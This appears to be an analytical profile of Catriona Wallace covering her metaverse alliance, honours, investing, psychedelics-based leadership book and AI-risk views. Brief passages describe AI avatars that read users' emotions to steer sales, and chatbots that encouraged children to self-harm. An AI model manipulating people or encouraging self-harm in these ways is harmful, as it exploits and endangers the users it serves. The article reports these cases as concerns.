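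The charter's four aims were to develop good practice for designers, to advise on rules for platforms, to make the virtual, digital and physical worlds work together, and to include people whom technology companies tend to overlook. The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *Responsible Metaverse Definitions & Strategy* also sets out a strategy model for companies, a list of 33 items ranging from risk management and safety by design to brand positioning, sales processes and "scaling strategy". Companies can use the list as a reminder of which departments to involve, but it sets no standard that a company could fail to meet.

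Rosenberg supplied the more precise proposals. His worry was a feedback loop. A headset can record where people look, how they walk, their facial expressions and even their heart rate. Software can infer what they feel from this, and an AI-controlled avatar that looks like any other visitor can adjust its sales pitch until it works. The white paper by Wallace and Rosenberg, written for the standards body Standards Australia with two contributors from another safety group, proposed four rights that would break this loop at different points:

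- *Experiential authenticity*: people should know when an encounter is an advertisement.
- *Emotional privacy*: platforms should not assess or store people's emotional reactions.
- *Behavioural privacy*: platforms should not build profiles of what people do in order to predict what they will do next.
- *Human agency*: no system should use this data in real time to change what people see and so steer their decisions.

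These proposals do not depend on headsets becoming popular. A chatbot that reads a customer's mood could run the same loop.

### How big was the metaverse?

The Alliance often cited about 470 million metaverse users. In February 2023, Wallace predicted that the metaverse would be a predominant way of interacting at work and in life within three to five years. Her own white paper, published three months later, contains good reasons for doubt. Meta had wanted 500,000 daily users for its Horizon world in 2022 but had not reached 200,000. Two heavily funded rivals, Decentraland and Sandbox, were thought to have fewer than 1,000 each. The large numbers came from games such as Roblox, which had more than 58 million daily users. Most of these users need no headset and would not say they were in a metaverse.

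The report she wrote with Gradient staff for the New South Wales Government is more cautious than her interviews. Lu and colleagues described the metaverse as a collection of separate applications at an early stage, "contrary to marketing hype". Their 16 recommendations were mostly modest, including examining the legal questions, training staff, trying one pilot project (such as a virtual tour of the Sydney Opera House), and borrowing from the state's existing rules for AI. They also rejected the idea that NFTs, which are blockchain records of ownership, let people truly own virtual goods, because the company running a virtual world decides whether to honour the record. A few months later, Wallace told Protiviti's listeners about the "huge opportunities" for brands to sell NFTs.

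### Police and Interpol

Three decades after leaving the police force, Wallace said in the Protiviti interview that she had just begun advising Interpol's Metaverse Expert Group, which brought in outside specialists to work out how to police virtual worlds. Klain also sat on the group, and the Alliance was one of several organisations with a member in it.

In June 2023 the Alliance held a 90-minute online meeting with speakers from Interpol and the Australian Federal Police. The Alliance's resulting paper, *Policing in the Metaverse* (2023), includes Interpol's draft list of ten kinds of crime, from financial crime to assault and terrorism. It also explains why jurisdiction is difficult. If someone in Sydney assaults the avatar of someone in Oslo on an American company's servers, police must decide where the crime happened, and the evidence they need is probably in another country.

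A second paper, also called *Policing in the Metaverse* (2023), followed in November. Participants in that discussion thought that existing criminal groups were moving into the metaverse and that it had not produced new ones. The Alliance recommended more training for police, including time in virtual worlds, and a network for agencies to share ways of disrupting crime.

Wallace sometimes claimed more than her evidence supported. In May 2023 she said that criminals had used avatars operated by generative AI to groom and blackmail children in the "Darkverse". Three months earlier, recounting what federal police had told her, she had said only that the avatars were "potentially" drawing on AI-generated content. The June paper omitted the Darkverse because the subject needed more research.

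### What came of it

The Alliance has mainly held meetings and published papers. Its first event, in October 2022, brought together officials from Australia and New Zealand. The Alliance's *Metaverse Policy Think Tank* (2022) lists proposals that include bans on emotional profiling and on immersive advertising to children. None of the proposals appears to have become law through the Alliance's efforts.

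The Alliance's best claim to practical influence is through Standards Australia. When the white paper came out, Standards Australia's *Metaverse risks & consumer safety requirements highlighted in new whitepaper* (2023) announced a plan for an expert committee on the subject. In June 2025, Standards Australia published a standard on children's safety in the metaverse, one of the areas that Wallace and Rosenberg had recommended (Standards Australia, 2025). The white paper probably helped start that work, but Standards Australia did not mention the Alliance, saying only that it had consulted closely with government and industry. The standard offers guidance, which companies are free to ignore.

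In Standards Australia's research for the launch, 83 per cent of the parents surveyed and 70 per cent of the teachers did not know or were unsure what the metaverse was, although 75 per cent of the teachers said that their pupils used it for learning.

As of 2026, the Alliance looks dormant. Its *Resources* page lists only two of the three policing papers it had planned, and none of the Alliance's own material there is clearly later than November 2023. Its *Initiatives* page still has registration invitations for events held in October 2023. Klain is back at Gradient Institute, whose *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* lists her as business operations manager, though the Alliance's contact page still gives email addresses for her and Wallace.

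## Board roles, honours and current positions

Besides running organisations, Wallace has held board, advisory and academic posts. Her biographies disagree about these posts, mostly because event organisers and agencies keep old versions online. Four of the biographies can be dated well enough to be useful. ADAPT's is probably from between October 2021 and July 2022, because it lists Ethical AI Advisory as part of Gradient but omits the Responsible Metaverse Alliance. SXSW Sydney used another for an event in October 2023. A speaker page from the UN Global Compact Network Australia refers to 2023 as past and to a book due in 2025. Day One's profile was online in June 2026.

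| Body | What it does | Her role | Dates that can be shown | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boab AI | Invests in Australian AI companies that are ready to sell abroad | Director, later chair | 2021 to 2026 | Current, by her own account |
| Australian Graduate School of Management | Business school at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) | Adjunct professor | About 2020 to 2026 | Current, according to her biography |
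| Reset Australia | Campaigns against digital threats to democracy | Board member | November 2020 to October 2023 | Probably ended |
| Garvan Institute | Medical research in Sydney, including cancer and immune disease | Board member | 2021 or 2022 to October 2023 | Probably ended |
| The B Team's AI Coalition | AI group within the B Team, a business leaders' organisation that Richard Branson co-founded | Co-chair | 2021 or 2022 to October 2023 | Probably ended |
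| Federal Government's AI Action Initiative | Probably connected with the government's 2021 AI Action Plan | Team member | 2021 or 2022 to October 2023 | Probably ended |
| Smarter Regions CRC | Presumably research for regional Australia (a CRC is a research partnership with industry) | Board member | 2021 or 2022 | Unconfirmed |

"Probably ended" means the two later biographies omit the post. Both are long and mention Boab AI and the adjunct professorship, so she would have had little reason to leave out a seat at a well-known medical institute if she still held it. The October 2023 end dates are less certain. SXSW Sydney's biography also lists her as a director of Gradient, a post she had probably left by then, so its other entries may have been out of date too.

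Reset Australia named her as a board member when it launched in November 2020, so that seat is the best supported of her former posts. Smarter Regions is the least supported, because only ADAPT's biography lists it.

An adjunct professor usually has an honorary or part-time connection with a university and a main job elsewhere. Some versions of Wallace's biography omit "adjunct", including one from the agency Celebrity Speakers, which calls her a "Professor".

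### Backing other founders

In 2015, before her investment work and while she was running Flamingo, Wallace led a project to set up The Ventura, a co-working space for start-ups led by women. Tenant companies had to be less than three years old, with revenue under A$1 million and a woman as founder, co-founder or chief executive.

Wallace's own experience gave her reasons to think that women founders needed help. She told Day One in April 2026 that investors had offered Flamingo A$1 million if she took out her nose ring, and that others had complained to her board that she had not brushed her hair before a talk. She estimates that companies led by women still get less than 3 per cent of funding internationally, compared with 1 or 2 per cent when she was raising money.

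Through Boab AI, Wallace moved from raising money to investing it. Artesian's *Twenty years of building the parts that were missing* explains how Boab AI works. Artesian, an investment firm, put in A$8 million and the Victorian Government A$1.5 million. Each company that Boab AI selects gets A$300,000 at entry and can draw up to A$5 million later. Boab AI supported 32 companies over four years. If all 32 took the entry investment, it would total A$9.6 million, slightly more than the original pool, so the larger follow-on sums must depend on other money. Boab AI also leads a federally funded service that gives free advice on AI to businesses with fewer than 200 staff.

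A press release on the news site Influencing named Wallace as a director of Boab AI in the year it launched. Biographies from 2021 to 2023 describe her as executive chair, and later ones as chair. Artesian credits Andrew Lai with running the programme and does not mention her. This is consistent with a chair who oversees the programme without managing it, but it leaves her own statements as the main evidence that she is still at Boab AI.

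In the Day One interview, she said that of every ten AI companies her fund backs, it expects seven to fail, two to have average results and one to do well enough to pay for the rest. She was also much franker about Flamingo than her biographies are, saying "we were hugely successful until eventually we failed".

She also coaches start-ups, and starts each monthly call by asking for the previous month's sales, the cost of winning a customer and the cash in the bank. Almost none of the chief executives can answer, she said. She advises women to leave stories of personal hardship out of a pitch unless they give an investor a reason to invest. She asks investors to have another woman in the room. When a female founder is pitching, Wallace restates the founder's point and checks that she has understood it, so that the others hear it twice.

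Wallace became better known to the public as an investor on *Shark Tank Australia*, a television programme where entrepreneurs pitch for funding. She first turned the job down because she did not think she behaved like a shark. Network 10's *Dr Catriona Wallace Explains Why She Doesn't See Herself As A 'Shark'* listed her as one of five new investors, with Sabri Suby, Davie Fogarty, Jane Lu and Robert Herjavec, who came from the American version. She appeared in the 2023 season and now describes herself as a former Shark. The diversity of the contestants surprised her most, according to Women's Agenda's *Dr Catriona Wallace shares why she is "still smouldering"*.

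### The honours and how biographies word them

Most of Wallace's honours are real awards from identifiable organisations, but they tend to grow in the retelling.

The best-known example is the business and entrepreneur category of *The Australian Financial Review*'s Women of Influence awards, which she won in October 2018. Judges chose the category winner from that year's candidates. ADAPT's biography says she was recognised as "the Most Influential Woman in Business & Entrepreneurship", and the American booking agency AAE Speakers Bureau adds "Australia's" in front, which makes the prize sound like a national ranking. Day One's 2026 profile uses the more defensible phrase "one of the Most Influential Women". The award came at an awkward time, as Flamingo's share price was falling.

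The Royal Institution of Australia, a charity that promotes science to the public, honoured her in about 2019. Her biographies call her one of the country's "most eminent scientists" (World Science Festival Brisbane) or "most pre-eminent scientists" (ADAPT), which might lead readers to mistake the institution for an academy that elects researchers for their discoveries. None of the biographies mentions any scientific work for which she received the honour. Her doctorate was in a social science and she spent most of her career in business, so "scientist" is a generous description.

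Advance, a network for Australians living abroad, gave her its technology innovation award in 2017, when she was dividing her time between New York and Sydney. Later biographies call this "Advance Australia's highest award in Technology & Innovation", which makes a category award sound like a higher prize and gets the network's name slightly wrong. Advance Australia was the original name of an unrelated conservative campaign group.

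According to Advance's page, she had also recently won an award for technology entrepreneurs from the Pearcey Foundation, which recognises people in Australia's computing industry. Recent biographies usually omit this award and a 2018 Women in Finance award, though both relate more closely to her work at the time than the scientific honour does.

The Centre for Economic and Leadership Development, a British body, more recently gave her the title "Global Power Woman". For her class at the Lost Paradise festival, *AI, Consciousness and the role of psychedelics with Dr Catriona Wallace*, the organisers turned this into the much bigger claim that she is "one of the world's 50 most powerful women".

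Her latest major honour, and the best documented, is an honorary Doctor of Business from UNSW. UNSW's *Celebrating excellence* (2025) records that she received it in August 2025 for contributions to technology ethics, entrepreneurship and responsible technology, and that she was one of five recipients that month. UNSW gives these degrees to people with a record of outstanding service and a substantial link to the university. Her link is presumably her doctorate and her adjunct post.

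By November, AAE's profile credited her with "two PhDs". She has one research PhD. In an interview with Day One, she also said she had two, but immediately explained that the second was honorary. She described her PhD research as a study of 56 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, which compared how technology and human leaders affected employees' job performance and their contributions beyond their jobs.

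Looking back on Flamingo, Wallace told Day One that she had cared too much about reputation and being first. She said she should have spent less time on stage and more time asking customers how to improve the product.

### *Rapid Transformation*

Wiley published Wallace's second book, *Rapid Transformation: Shape the Future Now with Ancient Ritual, Awakened Thinking and Emerging Technology*, in the weeks around her honorary degree. The German bookseller lesen.de dates the 368-page book to 27 August 2025, while Late Knight Books (2025) gives 9 September, perhaps because the date differed between markets.

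Wallace thinks that AI, climate change, poor mental health and political polarisation are getting worse faster than ordinary leadership training can produce better leaders. She therefore proposes changing people quickly through ritual, altered states of consciousness and AI itself. The contents list from the bookseller Abbey's shows that she means ritual literally. One part of the book covers rites of passage and "initiated leadership" and ends with a toolkit for creating and conducting rituals. The next part covers expanded states of mind and psychedelics.

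*Dr. Catriona Wallace on AI's Existential Risks* (Foyster, 2025) describes the leaders this should produce as people who have healed from personal trauma and given up addictions and destructive habits. They are close to their families, communities and nature, and they protect vulnerable people and the planet.

*Rapid Transformation* treats the leader's inner life as decisive, which is a marked change from her doctorate on substitutes for leadership. The older theory suggests that competition, investors and weak regulation may push an AI company to release a product early, even if its chief executive has become wiser and kinder. Her case is stronger for founders who have firm control of their companies, because they can act on such a change in themselves.

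### Psychedelics and leadership

The book grew out of work she was already doing. According to the UN Global Compact Network Australia's page, by 2024 or early 2025 she was running leadership retreats based on traditional plant medicines and producing the podcast series *Psychedelics for Leaders*. She trained with the Shipibo people of Peru and presents herself as working between business and shamanism.

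Celebrity Speakers offers a keynote on the subject, covering the history and chemistry of psychedelics, the Indigenous traditions behind them, case studies of leaders who have taken them, and how to plan a calendar of "peak experiences". The pitch begins with Australia's decision in 2023 to allow some psychedelics in therapy. Under that decision, authorised psychiatrists may prescribe only MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and psilocybin for depression that other treatments have not helped. It did not cover use by executives to improve their leadership, and evidence that a drug helps seriously ill patients is little guide to whether it improves a healthy manager's judgement. Case studies can't settle that either, because leaders who felt no benefit are less likely to be chosen for them.

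The agency also cites a 2024 Fifth Quadrant survey in which 31 per cent of Australians either had used psychedelics or were open to using them. The keynote's description warns that these substances are illegal in many countries and do not suit everyone, and Wallace told Foyster that their value depends on responsible use in the right setting.

### What she says about AI now

Wallace's public work in 2025 and 2026 has been mostly talks, interviews and the book. AAE estimates her fee at $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance in person or online. AAE works for event organisers and does not represent her, so the figure is a guide.

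Her message about AI has become much darker since she was advising boards on biased algorithms. In October 2025 she told Foyster that AI was the greatest existential risk facing humanity and had a one-in-ten chance of wiping people out by the end of the century, a figure she attributed to Oxford University research. It probably comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford, who in his 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. Ord's estimate was his considered judgement, and it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential.

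She describes four kinds of danger from AI: AI that amplifies existing problems such as misinformation and conflict, people or governments who use it maliciously, systems that make decisions on their own, and accidents with systems whose aims do not match their makers'. She believed leaders had "maybe a year" to work out a response. More than a year has passed, so the phrase is better read as a call to hurry than as a forecast.

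Her most unusual idea is "digital animism", the view that AI is becoming a kind of new species and that people may have a better chance of living alongside it if they treat it with love and respect. This addresses at most half of her own list. Kindness towards an AI system might conceivably matter if the system acts on its own, but it will not stop a criminal from using the system or a false story from spreading.

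Her claims about children are better supported. She pointed Foyster to cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, and she wants technology companies to answer for such harm and governments to regulate them more strictly. The description of her main AI keynote says that "there are no real laws or regulations that govern AI". That was already out of date when AAE last updated her profile in November 2025, because the European Union's AI Act had come into force in August 2024 and its first bans had applied since February 2025.
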